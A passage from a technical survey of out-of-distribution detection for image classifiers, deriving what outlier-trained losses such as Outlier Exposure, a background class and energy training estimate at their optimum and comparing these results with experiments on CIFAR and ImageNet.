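Another experiment compared sketches of known classes with photographs of new classes. A detector that responds to new classes should give the sketches higher scores than the photographs. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first column uses the sketches as ID, and the other two use ordinary validation images.

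| Detector | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 46.4 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 39.9 | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ASH | 41.8 | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ViM | 31.8 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 30.7 | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| KNN | 26.3 | 76.0 | 59.3 |

Every detector's AUROC in the first column was below 50%, so each usually rated a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one. The simple baseline scored highest. If the goal is to detect classifier failures, some of these rejections are justified, because classifiers often misidentify sketches. Yang and colleagues checked this by counting only correctly classified sketches as ID and everything else as OOD. The baseline's AUROC rose to 76.8%, which supports this justification for the baseline's rejections. Mahalanobis reached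 only 51.0% and KNN 47.2%, so their low scores for sketches were almost unrelated to whether the classifier was right.

The other columns show how much detectors improve on the baseline. On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source than ImageNet, ASH beat the baseline by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH was 0.3 points worse than the baseline and ViM did not beat it. The largest improvement there was 0.9 points, from Max-Cosine, which compares features with the classifier's weights.

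Style differences between the sources could explain the lost gains, since a detector could exploit them on OpenImage-O but hardly at all on ImageNet-OOD. However, the two sets also contain different objects, and ImageNet-OOD is harder for every detector in the table. The newer methods may help more with easy images, as they did in the NINCO results for Max-Logit. The 13 convolutional networks also don't represent the networks on which detectors now do best. NECO's FPR of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD shows that a post-hoc detector can separate new classes from known ones when both come from the same source. But that result used EVA02-L, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the pretraining concern applies to it.

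Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should count as more familiar than another, and each AUROC should be near 50%. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated heavily blurred images as less familiar than ordinary photographs, and noisy images and renditions as more familiar. The response to such changes therefore does not require a trained network. The near-50% AUROCs are also evidence in favor of ImageNet-OOD, because they mean that detectors on a random network pick up no crude visual difference between its images and the known ones.

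Style alone does not explain which images detectors accept, however. With a ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image in the unit tests, though these look nothing like photographs. Most of the Food-101 donuts in NINCO also passed as in-distribution, despite their different source. The noise result with untrained networks also supports this. Some drastic changes in appearance don't lower a score, because it falls only if the features or logits move in a direction that the detector treats as unusual.

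### Unusual features and unknown classes

This leads to a more general explanation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on features or logits do not estimate whether an image comes from the training distribution. They estimate whether it produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. The classifier has seen only known classes during training.
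2. Only a small number of feature dimensions help to distinguish known images from unknown ones.
3. Without unknown images, there is typically no way to find out which dimensions those are.
4. A feature-based detector therefore measures distance in general, and a logit-based detector measures confidence among known classes.
5. Some unknown images have typical features and confident predictions, so these detectors will accept them whatever the threshold.

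The paper calls the resulting errors irreducible. This is necessarily true when an unknown image and a known one have exactly the same features, because any score that depends only on those features must be the same for both. When the features are merely similar, another formula may weigh the small difference more heavily. On the same network, ViM accepted 76% of the fur seals, while Mahalanobis accepted 98%. The word "irreducible" therefore fits a particular kind of score on a particular network better than it fits post-hoc detection in general.

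The results on clean tests agree with much of the argument. Detectors do worst on NINCO classes that look like a known class in some respect, such as the fur seal, which resembles the sea lion. A network can classify sea lions correctly among the 1,000 known classes without any feature that separates them from fur seals. The ImageNet-21K classifier had to learn the difference, and it classified most of those seals correctly. Step 3 also gets some support from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who reached much lower errors on Fi-ImageNet-1K by giving vision-language models the correct names of the unknown objects.

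Step 1 is weaker for many of the best current detectors because they use networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which have learned about thousands of classes outside ImageNet-1K. Feature-based detectors gain most from this pretraining, as one would expect if exposure to other classes supplies the missing dimensions. The argument therefore applies most strictly to networks trained only on the known classes, such as the 13 convolutional networks on which Mahalanobis and KNN did badly. But the fur seals show that pretraining does not always remove the problem, and the detector still has no information about which of the richer features to use.

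The question also changes in failure detection, where the aim is to catch wrong answers. Krumpl and colleagues compared how detectors treat correctly classified and misclassified known images. Maximum softmax probability separated correctly classified images from unknown ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. GRAM scored 89.7% on both, but it told correct classifications from incorrect ones no better than chance (50.0%, against 84.8% for maximum softmax probability). GRAM is therefore suited to finding new kinds of object, and maximum softmax probability to catching mistakes. These results do not refute the argument, which concerns detecting images from outside the training distribution, but they limit its practical importance.

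If the goal is to detect new classes, this argument is a reason to train the detector on examples of unknown images. Doing so removes the obstacle in step 3 but makes the result depend on the examples. A detector trained to tell known images from a set of outliers learns the features that separate those two groups, so it will get better at detecting a fur seal only if the outliers include something sufficiently like one.

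## The quantities that detectors trained on outliers estimate

What a detector learns about a fur seal depends on its training outliers and also on its training loss, and the losses look quite different from each other. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on outliers. Another method gives the outliers a class of their own, and a third lowers the overall level of the logits on them. In their 2022 paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a network would output if it minimised each of these losses perfectly. Every answer is built from the same two probabilities:

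- the in-distribution probability p(i|x), the probability that image x came from the ID data and not from the training outliers;
- the class probability p(y|x,i), the probability of known class y for image x, given that x is ID.

The results are exact, and most of the proofs take only a few lines.

### Equivalent scores

The derivation compares scores by how they rank images. Two scores are equivalent if they have the same AUROC on any data, which is true exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

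If f is a strictly increasing function of g, the two scores have the same AUROC and FPR. They rank images in the same order, with the same ties, and AUROC depends only on this ranking. The FPR is the same because every threshold on g corresponds to a threshold on f that accepts the same images.

For the other direction, suppose that f and g have the same AUROC on every test set. On a test set with one ID image x and one OOD image z, the AUROC is 1 if x scores higher, 0 if z does, and ½ if they tie. Since f and g agree on every such test set, they order every pair of images the same way, including ties. Therefore f is a strictly increasing function of g.

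Two scores can have the same AUROC on one test set and different AUROCs on another. Suppose a test set has two ID images, a and b, and one OOD image, c. From most to least likely to be ID, one score ranks them a, c, b and the other ranks them b, c, a. Both have an AUROC of 50%, but on a test set with only a and c, the first would have 100% and the second 0%.

### A binary classifier of ID images against outliers

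The simplest way to use training outliers is to ignore the class labels and train a network to tell ID images from outliers. Let p(x|i) be the density of the ID images at x, which measures how concentrated they are around that image, and p(x|o) the density of the outliers. Let p(i) and p(o) be the shares of the two kinds in training, and λ = p(o)/p(i). If q(x) is the network's estimate of the probability that x is ID, the expected loss is

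$$p(i)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid i)}\left[-\log q(x)\right] + p(o)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid o)}\left[-\log(1-q(x))\right]$$

A sufficiently flexible network can choose its output for each image separately, so it minimises the total by minimising the loss at each image. At image x, the ID term has weight p(i|x) and the outlier term has weight 1 − p(i|x), so the quantity to minimise is

$$-p(i\mid x)\log q(x) - (1-p(i\mid x))\log(1-q(x))$$

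This is a cross-entropy, and all the later derivations use the following fact. If t₁, t₂, … are fixed probabilities that add up to one, and the probabilities q_k add up to at most one, then −Σ t_k log q_k is smallest when q_k = t_k for every k. The value at any q minus the value at q = t is Σ t_k log(t_k/q_k). Since log u is at least 1 − 1/u, this difference is at least Σ (t_k − q_k), which cannot be negative because of the constraints on the two sums. The difference is zero only when q_k = t_k for every k.

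The best output of the binary classifier is therefore q(x) = p(i|x). Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of the densities:

$$p(i\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x\mid i)\,p(i)+p(x\mid o)\,p(o)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda}, \qquad r(x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x\mid o)}$$

For example, if images like x are three times as common in the ID data as among the outliers, then p(i|x) is 3/4 when the two kinds have equal weight (λ = 1) and 3/5 when the outliers have twice the weight (λ = 2). The ranking of images does not depend on λ, since r/(r + λ) increases with r for any positive λ, so the in-distribution probability and the density ratio are equivalent scores.

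If the unfamiliar test images come from the same distribution as the training outliers, thresholding the density ratio accepts the fewest of them among all rules that accept 95% of ID images. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the unfamiliar images come from a different distribution, the lemma no longer applies, and another score may be better.

### Density estimates

Some detectors use a generative model to learn the density p(x|i) from ID images, without labels or outliers, and treat images with low density as OOD. This approach may seem unrelated to binary classification.

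Uniform noise consists of images whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the outliers in the formula above are uniform noise, the density ratio r(x) = p(x|i)/1 is just the ID density. The ID density is therefore equivalent to the output of an optimal classifier trained to tell ID images from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues take this as further evidence that densities are insufficient for detecting unfamiliar images, since a classifier can learn to tell photographs from noise without learning much about photographs of other classes.

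This explanation depends on both the equivalence and how well a model can be estimated. If the exact ID density were zero on every photograph of an unknown class, a detector using it would be perfect, and so would the exact classifier against noise. But no finite training set determines those values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and the chance that uniform noise comes within a tenth of the brightness range of a particular photograph at every one is at most 0.2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻²¹⁴⁷. The classifier will never be trained on an example that looks like a photograph of an unknown class, so its output on such photographs depends on how the network happens to generalise. A generative model has the same problem, so both models' scores on these photographs are largely accidental.

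The equivalence also shows that a density depends on how the pixels are encoded. Suppose that images consist of one pixel with brightness v, and that the density is 1.0 at v = 0.25 and 1.5 at v = 0.75. If a camera stores v² instead, the density at each point is divided by 2v. It becomes 2.0 for the image with v = 0.25 and 1.0 for the image with v = 0.75, so their order reverses although the images are the same. Noise that is uniform in one encoding is not uniform in another, so the images are compared with different noise in each encoding. The ratio of two densities stays the same because both are divided by 2v.

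The 2019 method Likelihood Ratios uses such a ratio. It fits a second generative model to copies of the ID images with some pixels changed at random, and divides the first model's density by the second's. By the result for density ratios, the score is equivalent to an optimal classifier of original images against altered copies. These outliers are much closer to photographs than uniform noise is, but they show the same objects as the originals. A classifier can separate the two by detecting the altered pixels, which is little help in judging whether an object is new.

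### A background class

With labelled ID images, a network can also estimate the class probabilities. One way is to add an output for a "background" class, numbered K + 1, alongside the K known classes, give every outlier that label, and train on all K + 1 classes with ordinary cross-entropy.

For a given image x, the label is a known class y with probability p(i|x)·p(y|x,i) and the background class with probability 1 − p(i|x). By the fact about cross-entropy, these are also the network's best outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider two scores that a developer might compute from them. One is the probability that the image is not background:

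$$s_1(x) = 1 - q_{K+1}(x) = p(i\mid x)$$

The other is maximum softmax probability over the known classes:

$$s_2(x) = \max_{y\le K} q_y(x) = p(i\mid x)\,\max_y p(y\mid x,i)$$

The first is the same as the score of the optimal binary classifier, even though the network was also trained to predict classes. The class labels can improve the estimate of p(i|x), but they don't change the quantity being estimated. The second is high only if the image looks ID and the classifier also gives a fairly high probability to one class. It lies between s₁/K and s₁, because the largest of K class probabilities is between 1/K and 1.

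If the test images come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s₁ is optimal and s₂ can at best match it. But s₂ depends less on the choice of outliers. If an unfamiliar image resembles none of the training outliers, p(i|x) may be high, but an uncertain class prediction can still lower s₂.

Splitting the outliers into several classes leaves the optimum of s₁ unchanged, because the optimal probabilities of the outlier classes still add up to 1 − p(i|x). Roy and colleagues (2021) did this with images of skin diseases, where the outliers were labelled too, and detected unseen diseases considerably better than with a single background class. On this analysis, the gain must have come from better estimation, perhaps because the labels made the network learn features that distinguish diseases.

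### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure has only the K ordinary outputs. On ID images it uses the usual cross-entropy with the correct label, and on outliers it uses cross-entropy with an even spread, in which each class has probability 1/K. The outlier term has weight λ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y\mid i)}\left[-\log q_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid o)}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q_k(x)\right]$$

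At a single image, the first term again has weight p(i|x) and the second 1 − p(i|x). Collecting the factors in front of each log q_k(x) gives

$$-\sum_k t_k\log q_k(x), \qquad t_k = p(i\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,i)+\frac{1}{K}\,(1-p(i\mid x))$$

The t_k are not negative and add up to one, so this is another cross-entropy, and the best output is q_k(x) = t_k. (The paper reaches the same result by a longer route, with Lagrange multipliers.) A detector that scores images by the top class probability therefore has the score

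$$s_3(x) = p(i\mid x)\left[\max_y p(y\mid x,i)-\frac{1}{K}\right]+\frac{1}{K}$$

Training the network to spread its predictions evenly over the classes for outliers has the same expected loss as giving each outlier a uniformly random label every time it appears. So t_k can be interpreted as the probability of label k under this random labelling, which the network learns. It is an average of the true probability of class k for ID images and the equal probability given to every class for outliers, weighted by how likely the image is to be ID.

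For any given image, t_k increases with p(k|x,i), so the most likely class stays the same whenever p(i|x) is above zero. At its optimum, Outlier Exposure therefore lowers the classifier's confidence without reducing its accuracy.

The score s₃ equals s₂ + (1 − p(i|x))/K. The extra term is largest for images that look like outliers, so s₂ and s₃ can rank two images in opposite orders. The class probabilities also carry more weight in s₃ than in s₂. If they all equal 1/K, s₃ is 1/K whatever the value of p(i|x).

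A network with a background class can also produce s₃, by adding 1/K of the background probability to the top known-class probability. A separate binary classifier combined with an ordinary classifier of the known classes can produce it too. With either method, developers can choose the score after training. A network trained with Outlier Exposure gives s₃ directly and does not output the background and known-class probabilities separately.

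### Energy training

The energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σ e^{f_k(x)}, and the energy score is −E(x). As a post-hoc score it has the weakness described earlier, that ordinary training does not fix the common level of the logits. Liu and colleagues also proposed training that level with outliers. Their extra loss has two margins, m_in and m_out, with m_in below m_out. It penalises ID images whose energy is above m_in and outliers whose energy is below m_out:

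$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid i)}\max\{0,\,E(x)-m_{in}\}^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid o)}\max\{0,\,m_{out}-E(x)\}^2$$

The full loss adds a multiple of this to the usual cross-entropy on the ID images. A network can minimize both terms at once, because adding the same number c to all the logits lowers the energy by c and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The network can set the differences between logits so that its class probabilities equal p(y|x,i), then shift all the logits to reach the energy that minimizes the added term.

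To find that energy, take an image with p(i|x) strictly between 0 and 1. Below m_in, only the outlier penalty applies, and raising the energy reduces it. Above m_out, only the ID penalty applies, and lowering the energy reduces that. The best value must lie between the margins, where the derivative is zero if

$$p(i\mid x)\,(E-m_{in})+(1-p(i\mid x))\,(E-m_{out})=0$$

Solving for the score gives

$$-E^*(x) = p(i\mid x)\,(m_{out}-m_{in})-m_{out}$$

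The best energy is the average of the two margins, weighted by the probabilities that the image is ID or an outlier. If m_in = −20 and m_out = −5, for example, the score (the negative energy) is 18.5 for an image with p(i|x) = 0.9 and 9.5 for one with p(i|x) = 0.3. Since m_out is larger than m_in, the score increases with p(i|x) and is equivalent to s₁.

The formula does not hold when p(i|x) is exactly 0 or 1. If p(i|x) is 1, any energy at or below m_in is equally good, and if it is 0, any energy at or above m_out is. The loss therefore does not determine the order of images within either group.

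Energy training needs its margins because the loss has no minimum without them. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) writes the loss without margins, so that it only raises the score on ID images and lowers it on outliers. For a single image, this loss is proportional to (1 − 2p(i|x))·S, where S is the score. It keeps falling as S rises if p(i|x) is above one half, and as S falls if p(i|x) is below one half. An exact solution would therefore send S to plus or minus infinity and lose the distinction between an image with p(i|x) = 0.6 and one with 0.99.

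The energy score came from density estimation. In principle, −E(x) could equal the logarithm of the ID density up to a constant, but controlling that constant requires an intractable integral over all possible images. Training with outliers avoids the integral, but the optimal score then ranks images by their probability of being ID rather than one of the chosen outliers, and no longer by their density.

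The table collects the results:

| Method | What it trains against | Score at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | training outliers | s₁ |
| Density model | no outliers; corresponds to uniform noise | equivalent to s₁ for uniform noise |
| Likelihood Ratios | ID images with altered pixels | equivalent to s₁ for the altered images |
| Background class, 1 − background probability | training outliers | s₁ |
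| Background class, top known-class probability | training outliers | s₂ |
| Outlier Exposure, top class probability | training outliers | s₃ |
| Energy training with margins | training outliers | equivalent to s₁ |

The detectors in the first three rows share a formula but have little in common, because their outliers are so different. Changing the outliers changes what s₁ means, but switching between a background class and energy training with the same outliers does not.

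### Two images in opposite orders

Two invented images show that the scores can disagree. Suppose there are ten known classes. Image x has an in-distribution probability of 0.9 and a top class probability of 0.3, so it looks familiar but the classifier is unsure of its class. Image z has an in-distribution probability of 0.3 and a top class probability of 0.85.

| Score | Image x | Image z | Ranked higher |
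|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.9 | 0.3 | x |
| s₂ | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 | x |
| s₃ | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.325 | z |

The correct order of x and z depends on what the images show. If x is a poor photograph of a known object and z is an outlier that resembles a known object, s₁ and s₂ order them correctly. If x shows a new object in the style of the ID photographs and z shows a known object in an unusual style, s₃ does.

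The order can also depend on λ, the weight of the outliers in training. Changing λ leaves the density ratio r(x) alone, so it cannot change the order under s₁. But s₂ and s₃ multiply p(i|x) by another factor, and λ affects how much p(i|x) varies between images. For the same two images, with density ratios of 9 and 3/7, the results are:

| λ | In-distribution probability of x and z | s₂ of x and z | s₃ of x and z |
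|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.46 | 0.28 and 0.39 | 0.29 and 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.27 and 0.255 | 0.28 and 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.26 and 0.23 |

Both scores rank z above x when λ = 0.5 and x above z when λ = 2. A small λ pushes p(i|x) towards 1 for most images, so the class probabilities decide the ranking. Changing λ can therefore change the optimal detector for Outlier Exposure, but not for a background class scored with s₁.

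The difference between s₂ and s₃ shrinks as the number of classes grows. Since s₃ − s₂ = (1 − p(i|x))/K, the two scores can order a pair of images differently only if the images' s₂ values are less than 1/K apart, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet, s₂ and s₃ should therefore give almost the same error rates, except on images where both scores are close to zero.

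### Euro coins and poker chips

The order of two images with similar scores can matter. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a task in which s₃ fails completely on half of the ID images. The classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. Each coin has a national side, with a design unique to its country, and a common side that is the same for all countries. Half of the training photographs from each country show the national side and half show the common side. The training outliers are photographs of poker chips, which are easy to tell apart from euro coins.

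An ideal classifier is certain of the country when it sees a national side. When it sees a common side, it can only give each of the K countries a probability of 1/K. Its two probabilities and the three scores are then:

| Photograph | In-distribution probability | Top class probability | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 1/K | 1 | 1/K | 1/K |
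| Poker chip | 0 | not defined | 0 | 0 | 1/K |

Under s₃, a common side and a poker chip have the same score. The paper mistakenly takes p(i|x) to be 1 for the chip and gets an s₃ of 1. The chip is an outlier, so its p(i|x) is 0 and its s₃ is 1/K, as the paper's next sentence correctly gives for a network with a background class.

If the OOD test images are also poker chips, a detector using s₃ has an FPR of 100%. To accept 95% of ID images, it must accept common sides, and chips have the same score, so it accepts all of them too. Its AUROC is 75%, because a national side always scores higher than a chip and a common side always scores the same. With s₁ or s₂, the FPR is 0% and the AUROC is 100%.

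The failure comes from the Outlier Exposure loss itself. The labels of the common-side photographs are, on average, spread evenly over the countries, and the loss also uses an even spread as the target for chips. If the training set has the same common-side photographs for every country, and every training step uses the full data, the loss pushes the network toward the same even prediction for both kinds of image. More data or longer training would not help.

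A better score formula could not fix this, at least for the common side, because all K outputs are 1/K for both the coin and the chip, so the class probabilities do not distinguish them. A background class keeps the distinction because it adds an output. The energy score uses the common level of the logits, but the Outlier Exposure loss does not train that level because the loss depends on the logits only through softmax.

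For many other images, the optimal outputs do determine p(i|x). Each output is at least (1 − p(i|x))/K. If the classifier can rule out at least one class, the smallest output equals this bound, so p(i|x) is 1 − K times the smallest output. A national side has a smallest output of 0 and therefore an in-distribution probability of 1. The calculation fails for a common side because no country can be ruled out. It would also be unreliable in a trained network, since with 1,000 classes an error of 0.0001 in the smallest output would change the result by 0.1.

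Although s₂ separates the coins from the chips, the margin is narrow. A common side scores 1/K, so a chip must score below that. If the classifier happens to be sure of a country when shown a chip, the network's estimate of p(i|x) for the chip must be below 1/K, which is 5% for twenty countries and would be 0.1% for a thousand classes. With s₁, the estimate only has to be lower for chips than for coins.

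### What the derivation assumes

The results so far concern exact minimisers of the expected loss. Reaching one requires unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the solution, and training that finds it. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that their equivalences apply to this limit, that networks may approach it arbitrarily slowly, and that methods can have built-in tendencies that favour some solutions over others. Two methods with the same optimum may therefore behave differently when trained on the same images, for example by learning different features or generalising differently to photographs unlike the training outliers.

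Wu and colleagues argue that the losses interfere with classification during training, which an analysis of the optimum does not capture. One of their objections is that a training step can raise some of an outlier's logits. Suppose that a classifier with three classes gives an outlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Outlier Exposure lowers the logit of the first class but raises the other two, because their probabilities are below 1/3. The network then temporarily gives higher probabilities to the second and third classes, although the image shows neither.

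Energy training has a different conflict. If an ID image of the first class has the same three probabilities, cross-entropy pushes the first logit up by 0.3 and the others down by 0.2 and 0.1. The energy term without margins pushes all three up, by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With equal weights, the pushes on the two wrong classes cancel, and only the first logit moves. When the energy term has margins, shifting all the logits equally can satisfy both parts of the loss, so this conflict need not affect the solution, but it can affect how quickly or how well a network reaches it.

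Wu and colleagues also object that Outlier Exposure moves the features of outliers towards the middle of the feature space, where they may mix with those of known classes. A logit can also be high for an image far from every class average, so it is a poor stand-in for the likelihood of a class. Both problems could keep a network of limited capacity from reaching the optimum, and could lower the classification accuracy that Outlier Exposure preserves there. They don't contradict the theorem, because a network that reached the optimum would have found features that avoid them.

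The other main premise is a fixed distribution of training outliers. The ratio p(i|x) is undefined where neither ID images nor outliers occur, because it is zero divided by zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore assume that the outlier distribution gives every possible image some probability density, however small. In practice, a collection of photographs does not cover every possible image. If it contains no black squares, for instance, training does not constrain the estimate of p(i|x) for a black square, and the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

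The formula also shows how known-class images among the training outliers affect a detector. Suppose a share c of the outliers are a random sample of ID images. The new density ratio is 1/(c + (1 − c)/r), where r is the ratio for clean outliers. This increases with r, so the contamination does not change the order of the in-distribution probabilities, and s₁ is still an equivalent score. It only moves the density ratios towards 1. The orders under s₂ and s₃ can change, as they do when λ changes.

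Contamination does more damage when it is concentrated in a few classes. If plates make up 0.1% of the ID images and 1% of the outliers, and the plate photographs look alike in both, the density ratio for a plate is 0.1. If ID images and outliers are weighted equally, a plate's p(i|x) is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, compared with 100% for a known object that never appears among the outliers. A perfectly trained detector would then reject most plates at the usual threshold.

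## Whether trained networks bear out the equivalence

The proofs apply to networks that minimise their losses exactly, which no real network does. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained networks with each loss and measured their errors on image collections they had not seen in training. They conclude that the methods "perform similarly" if the training is the same. This holds on average over many test sets, but errors on single test sets can differ by twenty points or more, and most of these differences depend on the score.

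### The 2022 experiments

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The training outliers are nearly nine million general photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. Almost all the networks have the same 40-layer design and train for 100 passes through the ID images, with two outliers for every ID image and equal total weight on the two groups. One exception is energy training, which fine-tunes an already trained classifier for ten passes.

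To Outlier Exposure and the background class, both described in the previous section, Bitterwolf and colleagues add a shared network. It has K ordinary class outputs, trained only on ID images, and one more output trained to tell ID images from outliers. The two losses act on different outputs, so the tasks influence each other only through the layers below. The shared network and the background-class network both provide estimates of p(i|x) and of the class probabilities, so s₁, s₂ and s₃ can all be computed from either one, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of the training.

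The test sets for CIFAR-10 are SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 300 classroom photographs from LSUN, two kinds of noise, CelebA (faces), CIFAR-100 and a sample from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images that its makers have since withdrawn. For CIFAR-100, the group uses the same test sets but replaces CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 and drops CelebA, because CIFAR-100 has classes for men and women.

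They repeated both experiments with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers and added a fifth setting based on ImageNet. The mean FPR over the five settings was 60.83% for a plain classifier. The outlier-trained networks were much better and very close to each other:

| Training | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | – | – | 19.53 |
| Background class | 19.29 | 19.58 | 19.62 |
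| Shared network | 18.89 | 18.35 | 18.38 |

Energy training has no result in the ImageNet setting. Over the other four settings, its mean FPR is 24.1%, compared with 22.3% to 23.3% for the methods in the table.

The ImageNet setting, Restricted ImageNet, merges the animal classes of ImageNet-1K into nine broad ones, such as "dog", and uses the remaining classes as training outliers. A plain ResNet-50 has a mean FPR of 36.7%, and the outlier-trained versions range from 2.6% to 4.8%. Nearly all of their remaining errors are on photographs of flowers, where they accept between 10% and 23%, compared with less than 0.5% of the aircraft and car photographs. ImageNet-1K has classes for aircraft and for several kinds of car, so the networks saw similar images as outliers, but it has very few flower classes. Some accepted flower photographs may also be correct decisions, because "insect" is one of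 the nine known classes and a photograph of a bee on a flower is therefore ID, but nobody appears to have counted these.

None of the five settings has more than 100 known classes, so the experiments do not show how the methods compare on ImageNet-1K itself.

### Differences on single test sets

The table gives the FPR in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and OpenImages as the outliers. The last column also averages over the classrooms and the two kinds of noise, on which every outlier-trained network has an FPR at or close to zero.

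| Network | Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | top class probability | 47.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Background class | s₁ | 2.4 | 1.0 | 72.0 | 56.4 | 18.8 |
| Shared network | s₁ | 4.7 | 0.9 | 77.5 | 53.9 | 19.6 |
| Energy training | equivalent to s₁ | 10.4 | 0.2 | 65.6 | 54.0 | 18.6 |
| Background class | s₂ | 7.5 | 6.3 | 55.2 | 44.6 | 16.5 |
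| Shared network | s₂ | 8.6 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 42.8 | 16.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | s₃ | 9.6 | 0.5 | 54.1 | 42.3 | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the three networks scored by s₁ or its equivalent have FPRs between 65.6% and 77.5%, and the others between 54.1% and 58.8%. Outlier Exposure and the background class use quite different losses but give similar errors when both scores use the class probabilities. Changing the score on the background-class network, without retraining, changes its FPR on CIFAR-100 by 17 points. This supports the derivation better than the small spread of the averages does.

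The difference is too large to come from random variation between training runs. Over five runs with the background class, s₁ had an average FPR of 3.9% on SVHN and 73.0% on CIFAR-100, while s₂ averaged 8.5% and 55.4%. The standard deviations were at most 1.6 points.

The formulas explain both directions of the change. Since s₂ multiplies p(i|x) by the top class probability, it lowers the score of any image whose class is uncertain, including ID images. Take an invented test with 20 ID images. All have p(i|x) = 0.999, 18 have a top class probability of 1, and the other two have 0.5. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must accept 19, so its threshold is 0.999 under s₁ and about 0.5 under s₂. Now add two OOD images:

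| Image | p(i\|x) | Top class probability | Under s₁ | Under s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6, rejected | 0.57, accepted |
| Lamp from CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.999, accepted | 0.40, rejected |

The house number looks unlike the ID images, so p(i|x) alone is enough to reject it, and the class probability only adds noise and lowers the threshold. The lamp looks like an ID image in everything but its content, so only the classifier's uncertainty can identify it as OOD.

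The effect is stronger with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, because the classifier is right only 77% of the time and many ID images have uncertain classes. Going from s₁ to s₂ raises the background-class network's FPR on SVHN from 11.6% to 37.1%. The better score therefore depends on the dataset. Over five runs, the background class had a mean FPR of 19.2% with s₁ and 16.0% with s₂ on CIFAR-10, but 31.1% and 35.5% on CIFAR-100. These differences nearly cancel when the two datasets are averaged, which is partly why the five-setting table looks so even.

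Outlier training can also make detection worse. A plain CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 80.6% of CIFAR-10 images, while the outlier-trained networks accepted between 82.7% and 95.3%. On the same task, the shared network scored by s₁ had an AUROC of 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

The scores s₂ and s₃ can rank images differently in theory, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment their results on the same network and test set never differed by more than half a point. The derivation also predicts that a larger outlier weight λ in Outlier Exposure should make p(i|x) matter more and the class probabilities less, and the results matched this prediction. As Bitterwolf and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 2, the FPR fell at every step on unseen OpenImages photographs, from 12.6% to 1.7%, and rose at every step on CIFAR-100, from 48.4% to 56.0%.

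Known classes in the Tiny Images test set might explain the high error there. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images but do not report searching for other photographs of the same classes. Other photographs of cats, ships and trucks almost certainly remain in the full collection, though this is an inference, and it does not show how many are among the 30,080 consecutive images used for testing.

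For CIFAR-10, the results give a rough upper limit on the share of known-class images in the test set. When the training outliers came from another part of the same collection, the background-class network accepted only 4.43% of the test images. If it accepts known-class images there as often as it accepts CIFAR-10's own, 95% of the time, they make up at most 4.43 / 0.95 = 4.7% of the test set. This limit would not hold if the training outliers also contained many known-class images, because the network would have learned to reject them. If it holds, contamination explains little of the 42% to 56% in the table. For CIFAR-100, the lowest error on this test set is about 40%, so the same calculation gives no useful limit.

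### Shared and separate training

The two probabilities can also come from two separate networks, one that classifies ID images and one that distinguishes them from outliers. This makes no difference at the optimum, but in the experiments separate networks did worse when the two estimates were combined with s₃. Their mean FPR was 21.40% on CIFAR-10 and 41.94% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.06% and 33.06% for the shared network.

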